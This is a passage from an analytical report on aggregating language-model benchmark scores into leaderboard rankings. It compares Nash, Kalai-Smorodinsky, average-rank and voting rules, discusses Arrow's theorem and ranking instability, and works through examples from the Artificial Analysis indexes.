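| Above 40% | C |

With equal weights, Maths has a 33% share and D wins, but raising that share by just over two percentage points makes B the winner.

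## How rankings change when models are added or removed

Every release changes a leaderboard's list of models, and a new model can change the winner even if it ranks far from first. Suppose model E, the Maths specialist from earlier, does slightly better than guessing on the other two benchmarks and scores (30, 5, 56). It comes last under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, with a product of gains of 1,400, compared with 51,744 for D, and a smallest relative improvement of 0.07. But as before, it doubles the best Maths score, which changes the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice from B to C.

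The Nash choice is still D, but only because the baseline stays fixed. If the baseline is instead the weakest listed score on each benchmark, adding E lowers it from (65, 40, 10) to (30, 5, 10). C then has the largest product, 22,050, and D drops from first to third, with 12,444.

Adding near-copies of a model can change the winner under other rules. Suppose that instead of E, the list gains two slightly worse versions of D, with scores of (80, 65, 13) and (79, 64, 12). Neither sets a new best or worst score, so the bargaining choices stay the same. But the winner by average rank, the mean of a model's places on the benchmarks, changes from A to D. Both copies rank below D on every benchmark, so D's average rank stays at 2.33. They beat A only on Maths, where they push it from fourth to sixth, and its average rank worsens from 2 to 2.67.

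| Rule | Four models | With E | With two copies of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | A | A | A |
| Nash, guessing as baseline | D | D | D |
| Nash, weakest listed score as baseline | D | C | D |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, best listed score as ceiling | B | C | B |
| Average rank | A | A | D |
| Pairwise majority | A | A | A |

HELM, Stanford's collection of language model tests, long used mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the benchmarks. Without ties, this gives the same order as average rank. A model in place $r$ among $n$ models beats $n-r$ of the other $n-1$, so

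$$\text{mean win rate}=\frac{n-\text{average rank}}{n-1}.$$

The Borda count awards $n-r$ points for place $r$, so it gives this order too.

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) found that removing a low-ranked model from HELM could change which model ranked first. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko and colleagues), the later leaderboard HELM Capabilities switched to mean scores in 2025, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are listed. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (2026) also uses mean scores, taken over six tasks.

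Win rates are, however, harder to manipulate by training on the test tasks. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks and results for 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under average score. A plausible reason is that training on a task can put a model's score far ahead of the rest, but first place on that task brings only slightly more wins than second.

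Ratings based on votes between pairs of models also depend on which models are included, because each model's matches provide indirect evidence about its opponents. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) removed the most influential competitor from several sets of AI model and sports matches. In the most extreme cases, 28 of the remaining competitors changed rank and six of the top ten places went to different competitors.

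### Two conditions with the same name

Economists use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for two different conditions. Nash's condition, described earlier, requires that if D wins, it still wins after a losing model is removed. The other condition comes from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. Under it, whether D ranks above B may depend only on which of the two scores higher on each benchmark, not on the size of the difference or on any third model.

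The Nash rule with a fixed baseline satisfies the first condition but not the second, which is Arrow's. If D's Maths score drops from 14 to 13, D is still below B on Maths and above it on Quiz and Code. Arrow's condition therefore requires the overall order of D and B to stay the same, but D's product falls below B's. Average rank violates both conditions. D wins when the two copies are on the list and A wins when they are removed, although D is still available and the order of A and D is unchanged on every benchmark.

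Arrow considered a fixed set of candidates and let the votes vary. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) restate his independence condition for any number of models, so that it directly forbids a new model from reversing the order of two existing ones.

### Arrow's theorem with benchmarks as voters

Arrow proved in 1950 that his condition conflicts with four others that seem modest. With two or more benchmarks and three or more models, no method for combining the benchmarks' rankings meets all five conditions.

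| Condition | Meaning for benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for every possible combination of rankings |
| Social ordering | The overall ranking compares every pair of models and has no cycles |
| Weak Pareto | A model that is higher on every benchmark is higher overall |
| Independence | The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each benchmark |
| Non-dictatorship | No single benchmark always determines the overall order |

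The conflict is easiest to see for methods that treat all benchmarks alike and all models alike. With three benchmarks and no ties, independence then means that the result for a pair depends only on whether the benchmarks split 3–0 or 2–1. In the 3–0 case, weak Pareto requires the model that wins on all three benchmarks to rank higher. For the 2–1 case, suppose the benchmarks rank three models as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. X is above Y, Y is above Z, and Z is above X, each on two of the three benchmarks. Ranking each pair by the majority gives a cycle, and ranking each pair by the minority gives the reverse cycle. The only other option is to call a 2–1 split a tie. But with the rankings XYZ, XYZ and ZXY, Z would then tie with both X and Y even though X is above Y, which is impossible in a consistent ranking. Arrow's full theorem also covers methods that treat benchmarks or models unequally.

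Familiar methods each violate one condition. Average rank violates independence, pairwise majority can produce cycles, and ranking models by Quiz alone makes Quiz a dictator.

Arrow's theorem does not cover the Nash rule, because that rule uses scores as well as rankings. But the theorem can still apply to a method that uses scores. Suppose a method compares two models using only their scores, and its result does not depend on the unit or zero of any benchmark. On Maths, A scores 10 and D scores 14. An affine rescaling can turn these into 0 and 100, or into 50 and 51, so the method can use only the fact that D scores higher. This reduces the scores to rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies. A fixed baseline supplies a third point. With a baseline of 0, D's Maths gain is 1.4 times A's in any unit, and the Nash rule can use that ratio.

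To keep rankings stable when models are added or removed, each rule has to assume some way of comparing benchmarks. The Nash rule with equal weights assumes that doubling the gain on Maths makes up for halving the gain on Quiz. Kalai-Smorodinsky with fixed ceilings assumes that being halfway from baseline to ceiling is equally good on every benchmark. The plain average assumes that a point has the same value on every benchmark.

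In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) consider comparability a strong assumption when the objectives include both performance and computational efficiency. They proposed eight methods that use only rankings and measured the stability of several. They started with two random systems from the leaderboard of GLUE, an older language-understanding benchmark, and added the others one at a time. Across the 30 systems, additions changed the existing order an average of 8.0 times under the Borda count and 2.8 times under Copeland's rule, which subtracts each system's pairwise defeats from its pairwise victories. Additions never changed the order under the arithmetic mean or under the geometric mean, which is the Nash rule with a baseline of zero.

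### Diversity against stability

If all benchmarks rank the existing models identically, adding another model cannot reverse the order of any two of them by average rank. Zhang and Hardt measured how instability increases as benchmarks disagree more. Their diversity measure is 0 when all tasks give the same ranking and 1 when the rankings are as unrelated as random ones. Their sensitivity measure is the largest reordering that a computer search can find by making changes that ought to be irrelevant.

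One study took 11 leaderboards based on win rates and ranked the top fifth of the models on each by themselves. It then searched for the lower-ranked models that would reorder that top fifth the most if added. On more than half of the leaderboards, adding them moved some model in the top fifth by at least half of the places available.

On leaderboards that rank models by average score, adding a model cannot reorder the others, so the researchers instead simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings every score closer to chance without changing which models are better at the task. The table gives three of the results.

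| Leaderboard | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the places available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Diversity correlated with the share of reversed pairs at 0.96 for average scores and 0.61 for win rates. These correlations may overstate the relationship on real benchmarks, because the fitted lines include artificial benchmarks, such as a single task copied 100 times and a set of random scores. The reorderings are also worst cases, because the search could randomise nearly all of a task's answers.

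This instability in average scores is another case of the problem of units. If a share $\alpha$ of the answers stays correct and the rest are random, with an expected score of $p$, then a score of $s$ becomes $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)p$ on average, and the gain over $p$ becomes $\alpha(s-p)$. Randomising 60% of the answers on Quiz and Code therefore changes the order of the averages in the same way as marking Maths out of 250, and D overtakes A. With guessing as the baseline, multiplying every gain on a benchmark by the same number doesn't change the Nash order. It doesn't change the Kalai-Smorodinsky order either, if the ceilings shrink in the same proportion. For this kind of change, both methods can therefore avoid the trade-off that the paper's title calls inherent, although randomising still adds noise to the scores.

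### Cycles and reversals on HELM MMLU

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of failure in HELM's results for 23 older models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They treat metrics such as accuracy, response time and output length as voters, and combine these metrics separately within each subject. The next table shows one of the cycles they found, which is from the Formal Logic subject.

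| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so majority vote over the three metrics produces a cycle. Such cycles occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models. This allows tens of thousands of combinations per subject, so the result does not show that a typical comparison contains a cycle.

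For the second failure, they ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one pair of the original 15 changed order. On High School World History, the added model was a Llama 2 model, less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. One reversal among 105 pairs is a low threshold, but the change on High School World History occurred near the top of the ranking.

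Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and Gordienko and colleagues argue that this requirement is unreasonable for metrics that are systematically related. They examine three patterns that guarantee a majority ranking without cycles. The first two guarantee this only when the number of metrics is odd.

- *Single-peaked*: the models fit along one line so that, for every metric, models rank lower the farther they are from its best model in either direction. On Human Aging, one version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. With this last model in the middle of the line, all three rankings fit the pattern, and it wins by majority.
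- *Group-separable*: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric ranks one group entirely above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is higher.
- *Distance-restricted*: any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. The table gives the share in which each pattern held on all 57 subjects.

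| Pattern | All combinations | Accuracy metrics only | With time or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 41% | 99% | 33% |
| Group-separable | 35% | 88% | 27% |
| Distance-restricted | 13% | 79% | 4% |

The accuracy metrics differ only in how much extra text or formatting variation they accept, so their agreement is unsurprising. The patterns are least common when the metrics measure different things, which is when a rule for combining them matters most.

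A majority ranking can still exist when all three patterns fail. With accuracy, time and length as the metrics, at least one pattern held in 65% of cases, but majority voting gave a complete ranking in 81%, and one model beat all the others in 84%. The difference was larger on OpenML's 80 datasets, where the metrics were the accuracy, training time and prediction time of seven classifiers. Only four datasets had one of the patterns, but 40 had a complete ranking and 61 had a classifier that beat all the others. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

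The rankings also depend on the sample of questions. When the MMLU questions were resampled, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

### Reducing the dependence on the list

A leaderboard that passes a check for these patterns can still lose its majority winner when a new model is released. In the running example, the benchmarks' rankings of the four models are single-peaked along the line A, D, B, C, and A wins by majority. Suppose someone adds model F, with scores (86, 30, 12). F beats A on Quiz and Maths but loses to D, B and C on Code and Maths. The order of every existing pair is unchanged, but now no model beats all the others, and the recommended shortlist contains all five. The Nash choice is still D, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice is still B.

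Near-copies need a different remedy, such as counting a group of copies as a single opponent and ignoring comparisons within the group. When D and its two copies are grouped this way, A's win rate is 67% and D's is 56%, the same as before the copies were added. This method resembles sharing weight among duplicated benchmarks, and in both cases someone must decide how similar two items have to be to count as copies.

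Some voting rules resist copies without such a decision. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, four tasks rank three models 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten pairwise wins each. Adding a fourth model directly behind model 2 on every task breaks the tie. Model 2 then has 19 wins and model 1 has 16 (the paper misprints this as 17). The ranked pairs rule accepts majority results from the largest majority to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts 2 over 3 and 1 over 2, then skips 3 over 1, so the order is 1, 2, 3. With the fourth model, the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. But like other votes, ranked pairs ignores the size of score differences.

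Similar models can also fill the top places of a leaderboard, which matters to people who try only the first few. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) consider rankings based on users' votes. In one example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse, so the standard method puts the minority's three least favourite models on top. Haghtalab and colleagues instead aim for a ranking in which, for every $k$, at most about $1/k$ of users prefer the same excluded model to all of the top $k$. The ranking in the example fails this criterion at $k=3$, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three. The criterion protects large minorities of users, but it doesn't stop copies from affecting the order of other models.

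An evaluator who wants to keep win rates could compare every model with a frozen set of reference models. If P and Q, the earlier models, are the set, each model has six comparisons. B wins all six, A and D each win five, C wins four and E wins two. Adding E doesn't change any other model's result. But a model better than B could at most tie with it, so the evaluator would eventually have to replace the set.

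The choice of reference models also sets the scale. Q scores 18 on Maths, so B beats it with 20 and D does not with 14, while A's 10 and D's 14 count as equal. A win rate against a frozen set is a monotone function of the score, and averaging such win rates assumes that beating a reference model is worth the same on every benchmark. An evaluator could also freeze the population used to compute COPA's ranks, with the same consequence.

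Fixed baselines and ceilings seem preferable when the sizes of the differences carry information, because they prevent these reversals without reducing scores to a few levels. With the Maths ceiling fixed at 28, E's relative improvement in Maths is 2, but its smallest relative improvement is still 0.07, so B remains the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice. The evaluator will have to raise outdated ceilings from time to time, and many models may then change rank at once, but this will happen on an announced date. The Nash rule needs only a baseline, and a baseline set at the score expected from guessing doesn't change when models are added.

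## The rules applied to a current language model leaderboard

In the running example, the rules were bound to give different results, because the models that are best at Quiz and Code are worst at Maths. Real models may not show such a sharp trade-off. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a good place to check, since Google puts it at the top of its own model comparison table.

The index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, and each category counts for 25%. The table gives the weights for version 5.0.1. Artificial Analysis has since released version 5.0.2, which also combines nine evaluations.

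| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce spreadsheets, memos and slides for long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across business software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source code well enough for a maintainer to accept it | 15% |
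| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks from a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows from a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recall facts | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoid false answers | 5% |
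| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer questions from a revised Humanity's Last Exam | 10% |

Most of these scores are already percentages, but the result on AA-Briefcase is an Elo rating. It combines pass-or-fail checks on each piece of work with AI judges' comparisons of two models' work, for both analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to the common scale with

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000},$$

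and cuts off results below 0 or above 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest rating in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, at 1811, which converts to 0.656 and contributes 9.8 of a possible 15 points to the index. A lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 index points.

This conversion is an affine rescaling with a baseline of 500 and a unit of 2,000. As with other ways of scaling scores, the average depends on the unit and the Nash product depends on the baseline, as long as no rating reaches a cut-off. Dividing by 1,500 instead of 2,000 would raise AA-Briefcase's influence on the average by a third without changing its official weight. Artificial Analysis says it may update these numbers as models improve.

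In several of the evaluations, a model can't make up for one failure with success elsewhere in the same attempt. GDP.pdf counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion, and Terminal-Bench counts a task only if the model's solution passes every test. An attempt scores zero if it fails one essential check on FrontierCode or breaks one prohibition on AutomationBench-AA. The index then averages these scores, so a model can make up for a weak score on one evaluation with a strong score on another.

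Raschka (2026) calculates category scores from the published results. Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. Its official total, an average, is 26.0, which is twice its science score and obscures how low that score is. The geometric mean of the four categories is 23.7.

### Weights as exchange rates

The weights in an average determine how much of a gain on one score makes up for a loss on another. In version 4.1 of its leaderboard, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave factual accuracy a weight of 8% and non-hallucination (avoiding false answers) a weight of 4%, so one point of accuracy offset two points of non-hallucination. Version 5 raised the weights to 10% and 5%, which kept that ratio the same. In version 5, one point on AA-Briefcase, or 20 Elo points, also offsets three points on GDP.pdf.

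The exchange rate between answers can vary even when the rate between points is fixed. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, so one point of accuracy is 30 right answers. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions the model doesn't get right. If a model gets half the questions right, 1,500 remain, and two points of hallucination rate are 30 false answers. If it gets 80% right, 600 remain, and two points are 12 false answers.

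At high accuracy, this can even reward a model for declining to answer questions it would have got right. Suppose a model gets 2,400 questions right, gives 300 false answers and declines to answer the other 300. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and the two components contribute 8.0 + 2.5 = 10.5 index points. If it also declined 30 of the questions it would have got right, its accuracy would fall to 79% and its hallucination rate to 47.6%, and the components would contribute 7.9 + 2.62 = 10.52 points. The effect is tiny and requires an unusual combination of scores, but whoever chose the 10% and 5% weights probably didn't intend it.

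### What changed between versions

Version 4.0 also had four equally weighted categories, according to the news site The Decoder: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability. The best score was 50, compared with 73 in the previous version.

Version 4.1, released in June 2026, gave more weight to tasks that models do with tools. GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work, got the largest weight at 20%. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the best models. In version 4.2, released in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond for the same reason, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and gave more weight to tests with private questions, which are harder to train for. Version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA, and version 5 followed in October.

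Of the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, five are new to the index and four are revised from version 4.1. One of the revised evaluations, CritPt, now scores only 40 of its 70 physics problems, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 on every attempt. If two models always solve those 30, a 4-point lead on the full set becomes a 7-point lead on the remaining 40. At the same weight, CritPt therefore has 75% more influence on the order of the best models.

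These revisions can matter more than the choice between bargaining rules. Under version 4.3.2, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* shows the two models tied at 53. Under version 5.0, Google DeepMind gives their scores as 57 and 49. Fable 5.1 also led the older comparison's indexes for four fields of work, but by early November, with the new evaluations, Astra led in all four.

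### Eight models under the rules

No published study seems to have applied the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule by name to language model benchmark scores. Some evaluators take a geometric mean, which is the Nash rule with a baseline of zero. The calculations below are original to this report, but the scores come from other sources.

In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed 15 models on its indexes for six fields of work. These are the occupational indexes described earlier, not the four categories, but they share one scale and one date. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score in every field, so it reaches the ideal point and any Pareto-optimal rule must choose it. GPT-6 Astra comes second under every rule tried below. The following table gives the scores of the eight models with the next-highest averages, with Opus 5.5's scores as the ceiling.

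| Model | Finance | Strategy | Legal | Health | Engineering | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (Claude Opus 5.5) | 59 | 61 | 58 | 58 | 65 | 62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56 | 58 | 54 | 52 | 59 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | 58 | 52 | 54 | 58 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54 | 58 | 54 | 51 | 57 | 59 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 55 | 58 | 51 | 52 | 55 | 56 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 53 | 58 | 49 | 52 | 50 | 51 |
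| Muse Wonder | 51 | 54 | 47 | 49 | 49 | 51 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 49 | 50 | 46 | 45 | 54 | 49 |
| Grok 4.7 | 52 | 55 | 47 | 47 | 42 | 48 |

The main calculation uses zero as the baseline. The alternative baseline is the set of scores for Claude Haiku 5.5 (44, 39, 39, 37, 42 and 44), a cheaper model that a user might want to replace. The alternative ceiling is 100 in every field.

GPT-6.1 Terra is a useful case to work through. With a baseline of zero and Opus 5.5 as the ceiling, its relative improvements are

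$$\tfrac{49}{59}=0.83,\quad \tfrac{50}{61}=0.82,\quad \tfrac{46}{58}=0.79,\quad \tfrac{45}{58}=0.78,\quad \tfrac{54}{65}=0.83,\quad \tfrac{49}{62}=0.79,$$

so its smallest is 0.78. Its gains over Haiku 5.5 are 5, 11, 7, 8, 12 and 5, and their product is 184,800. The table shows the same quantities for all eight models. Average rank uses the published places among all 15 models, so lower is better.

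| Model | Average | Nash, baseline zero (geometric mean) | Nash, baseline Haiku (product, millions) | Smallest relative improvement, zero to Opus | Same, zero to 100 | Same, Haiku to Opus | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56.0 | 55.9 | 11.34 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 55.7 | 55.6 | 9.67 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 8.98 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 4.5 |
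| Muse Wonder Full | 54.5 | 54.4 | 5.87 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52.2 | 52.1 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 6.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 50.2 | 50.1 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 8.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48.8 | 48.7 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 9.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0 | 9.0 |

With either baseline, the Nash rule gives the same order as the average. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also gives this order with Haiku 5.5 as the baseline, and with a ceiling of 100 its order differs only by two ties. With a baseline of zero and Opus 5.5 as the ceiling, the rule moves Terra above Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Wonder. Average rank puts Sonnet 5.5 above Sol, and Grok 4.7 above Terra.

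Terra moves up because it is about equally far behind Opus 5.5 in every field, while Kimi K3.1 Pro gets 95% of the Opus score in strategy but only 77% in engineering. But Terra leads Kimi by only 0.776 to 0.769, and Artificial Analysis rounds the scores to whole points, so rounding could explain the lead. Grok 4.7's last place under Kalai-Smorodinsky is much clearer, because its engineering score is only 65% of the ceiling.

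With Haiku 5.5 as the baseline, Grok 4.7's gain in engineering rounds to zero, and it ranks just below Haiku in the published standings for that field. The Nash rule would therefore exclude Grok. But a user who never does engineering would have no reason to exclude it, since it beats Haiku in the other five fields.

Sonnet 5.5 overtakes Sol on average rank because of differences in strategy scores that rounding hides. Six models, including these two, have a rounded strategy score of 58, but Sonnet ranks second and Sol seventh. Without strategy, Sol would have the better average rank, at 3.6 to Sonnet's 4.0.

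Average rank also depends on how many versions of each model are on the list. Artificial Analysis tests several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before answering, so the top 15 entries on AA-Briefcase include only ten different models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model an index score of 43 at the lowest setting, which costs $1.42 per task, and 57 at the highest, which costs $6.24. A user who cares about cost should treat these settings as separate options.

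### Why the orders are so similar

A model that scores higher in one field usually scores higher in all six, and no sensible rule would rank a model below one that it beats in every field. AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase also make up a combined 45% to 70% of every field's index, so the six objectives are much less independent than one would expect from their names.

In addition, no model's scores are very uneven. For scores that lie fairly close together,

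$$\text{geometric mean}\approx\text{mean}-\frac{\text{variance}}{2\times\text{mean}}.$$

Grok 4.7 has the most uneven scores of the eight models, with a variance of 16.9, but its geometric mean is only 0.17 points below its average. For Terra the difference is 0.09. The Nash rule with a zero baseline can therefore rank two of these models differently from their averages only if those averages are within about a fifth of a point of each other. In the running example, model A's gains of 60, 70 and 10 have an average of 46.7 and a geometric mean of 34.8, a difference of about 12 points, which can easily change a ranking.

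Kendall's correlation measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The ten leading models form 45 pairs. Kalai-Smorodinsky, with a baseline of zero and Opus 5.5 as the ceiling, reverses two pairs compared with the average, which gives a correlation of 0.91. Average rank also reverses two.

*FinTrace* (2026) found even closer agreement when it combined its measures in other ways. The correlation with its original ranking was never below 0.974, which would correspond to a single reversed pair in a ranking of 13 models. This high agreement suggests that the ranking depends little on the choice of rule, but it doesn't test the choice of measures, because every ranking uses the same ones.

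### A list with less even scores

Google's comparison table covers a wider range of skills and includes Gemini 4 Carbon, which was missing from the list of 15. It has 11 individual benchmarks with a score for all five models. Ten of them use percentages, but Vending-Bench 2 reports a bank balance in dollars, so a plain average depends on how many points a dollar is worth. Carbon has the highest average whether the balance is in dollars or thousands of dollars. GPT-6 Astra comes second when it is in dollars, but Gemini 4 Argon takes second place, by 59.9 to 59.8, when it is in thousands.

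The next table avoids the problem by dividing each score by the best one listed for that benchmark, which sets the baseline at zero and the ceiling at that best score. A ceiling of 100% would not work because a bank balance has no maximum.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Average share of best score | Nash (geometric mean of shares) | Kalai-Smorodinsky (smallest share) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
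| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 90.2% | 90.0% | 81.6% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 86.1% | 85.0% | 56.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 71.1% | 69.0% | 32.9% | 4.8 |

Carbon wins under every rule, although it is not the best on every benchmark. Astra comes second by average and by product, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule puts Argon second because its smallest share is larger. Argon's smallest share is 81.6%, while Astra's is 74.6%, on a test of finding connections in very long texts.

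If a user already has Fable 5.1 and uses its scores as the baseline, the Nash rule would exclude Argon, which scores 1.3 points lower on FrontierSWE 2 and 2.1 points lower on OSWorld-2.1. Astra would then be second. Excluding Argon over such small differences seems harsh, because it does better on the other nine benchmarks, often by a wide margin.

The largest disagreement is between the Intelligence Index and all the other columns. Opus 5.5 is 8 points above Argon on the index but below it on every other measure in the table. Its balance on Vending-Bench 2 is $9,235, against Argon's $13,718, and it is also well behind on long texts. The index contains neither test. For these two models, the choice of benchmarks matters more than the rule used to combine them. Google chose the benchmarks in the table to present its own models, so there is no reason to think its selection is more balanced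 than the index.

How an evaluator runs a benchmark can also make more difference than the choice of rule. In Google's table, which uses Artificial Analysis' results for Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra scores 63.3% and Fable 5.1 scores 43.3%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* gives 68.1% and 40% for the same benchmark, with margins of error of a little over 3 points. One likely reason is that Snorkel AI ran Astra with different agent software, which lets a model use a computer. The benchmark has a weight of 15%, so Snorkel AI's figures would widen the gap between the two models on the index by about 1.2 points. GPT-6.1 Sol and Fable 5.1 differ by only half a point on the average of the six fields, so their order there is not very reliable.

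### When the scores miss what matters

All these calculations assume that the benchmarks cover what the user needs. The Intelligence Index consists mostly of English text, and Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. The index also largely leaves out writing style. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on version 4.3.2, but Artificial Analysis also compared their writing and estimates that a judge would find Fable's answer more natural-sounding 92% of the time and more eloquent 98% of the time. That could matter a lot to someone who wants help with speeches, but it may be irrelevant for coding.

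Even AA-Briefcase, which imitates projects that last several weeks, leaves out parts of real work. The model can't ask questions or get feedback during a task. It also starts each task without its own earlier work, so a mistake in the first week doesn't affect the third. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well a model asks questions or notices its own earlier mistakes.

Two models that tie on an index can have opposite strengths on its benchmarks, and another rule or other weights might then separate them. No rule can reflect a difference that none of the benchmarks measures. A user who suspects such a difference has to measure it, for instance by grading the leading models on a sample of the user's own work and adding the result as another objective.
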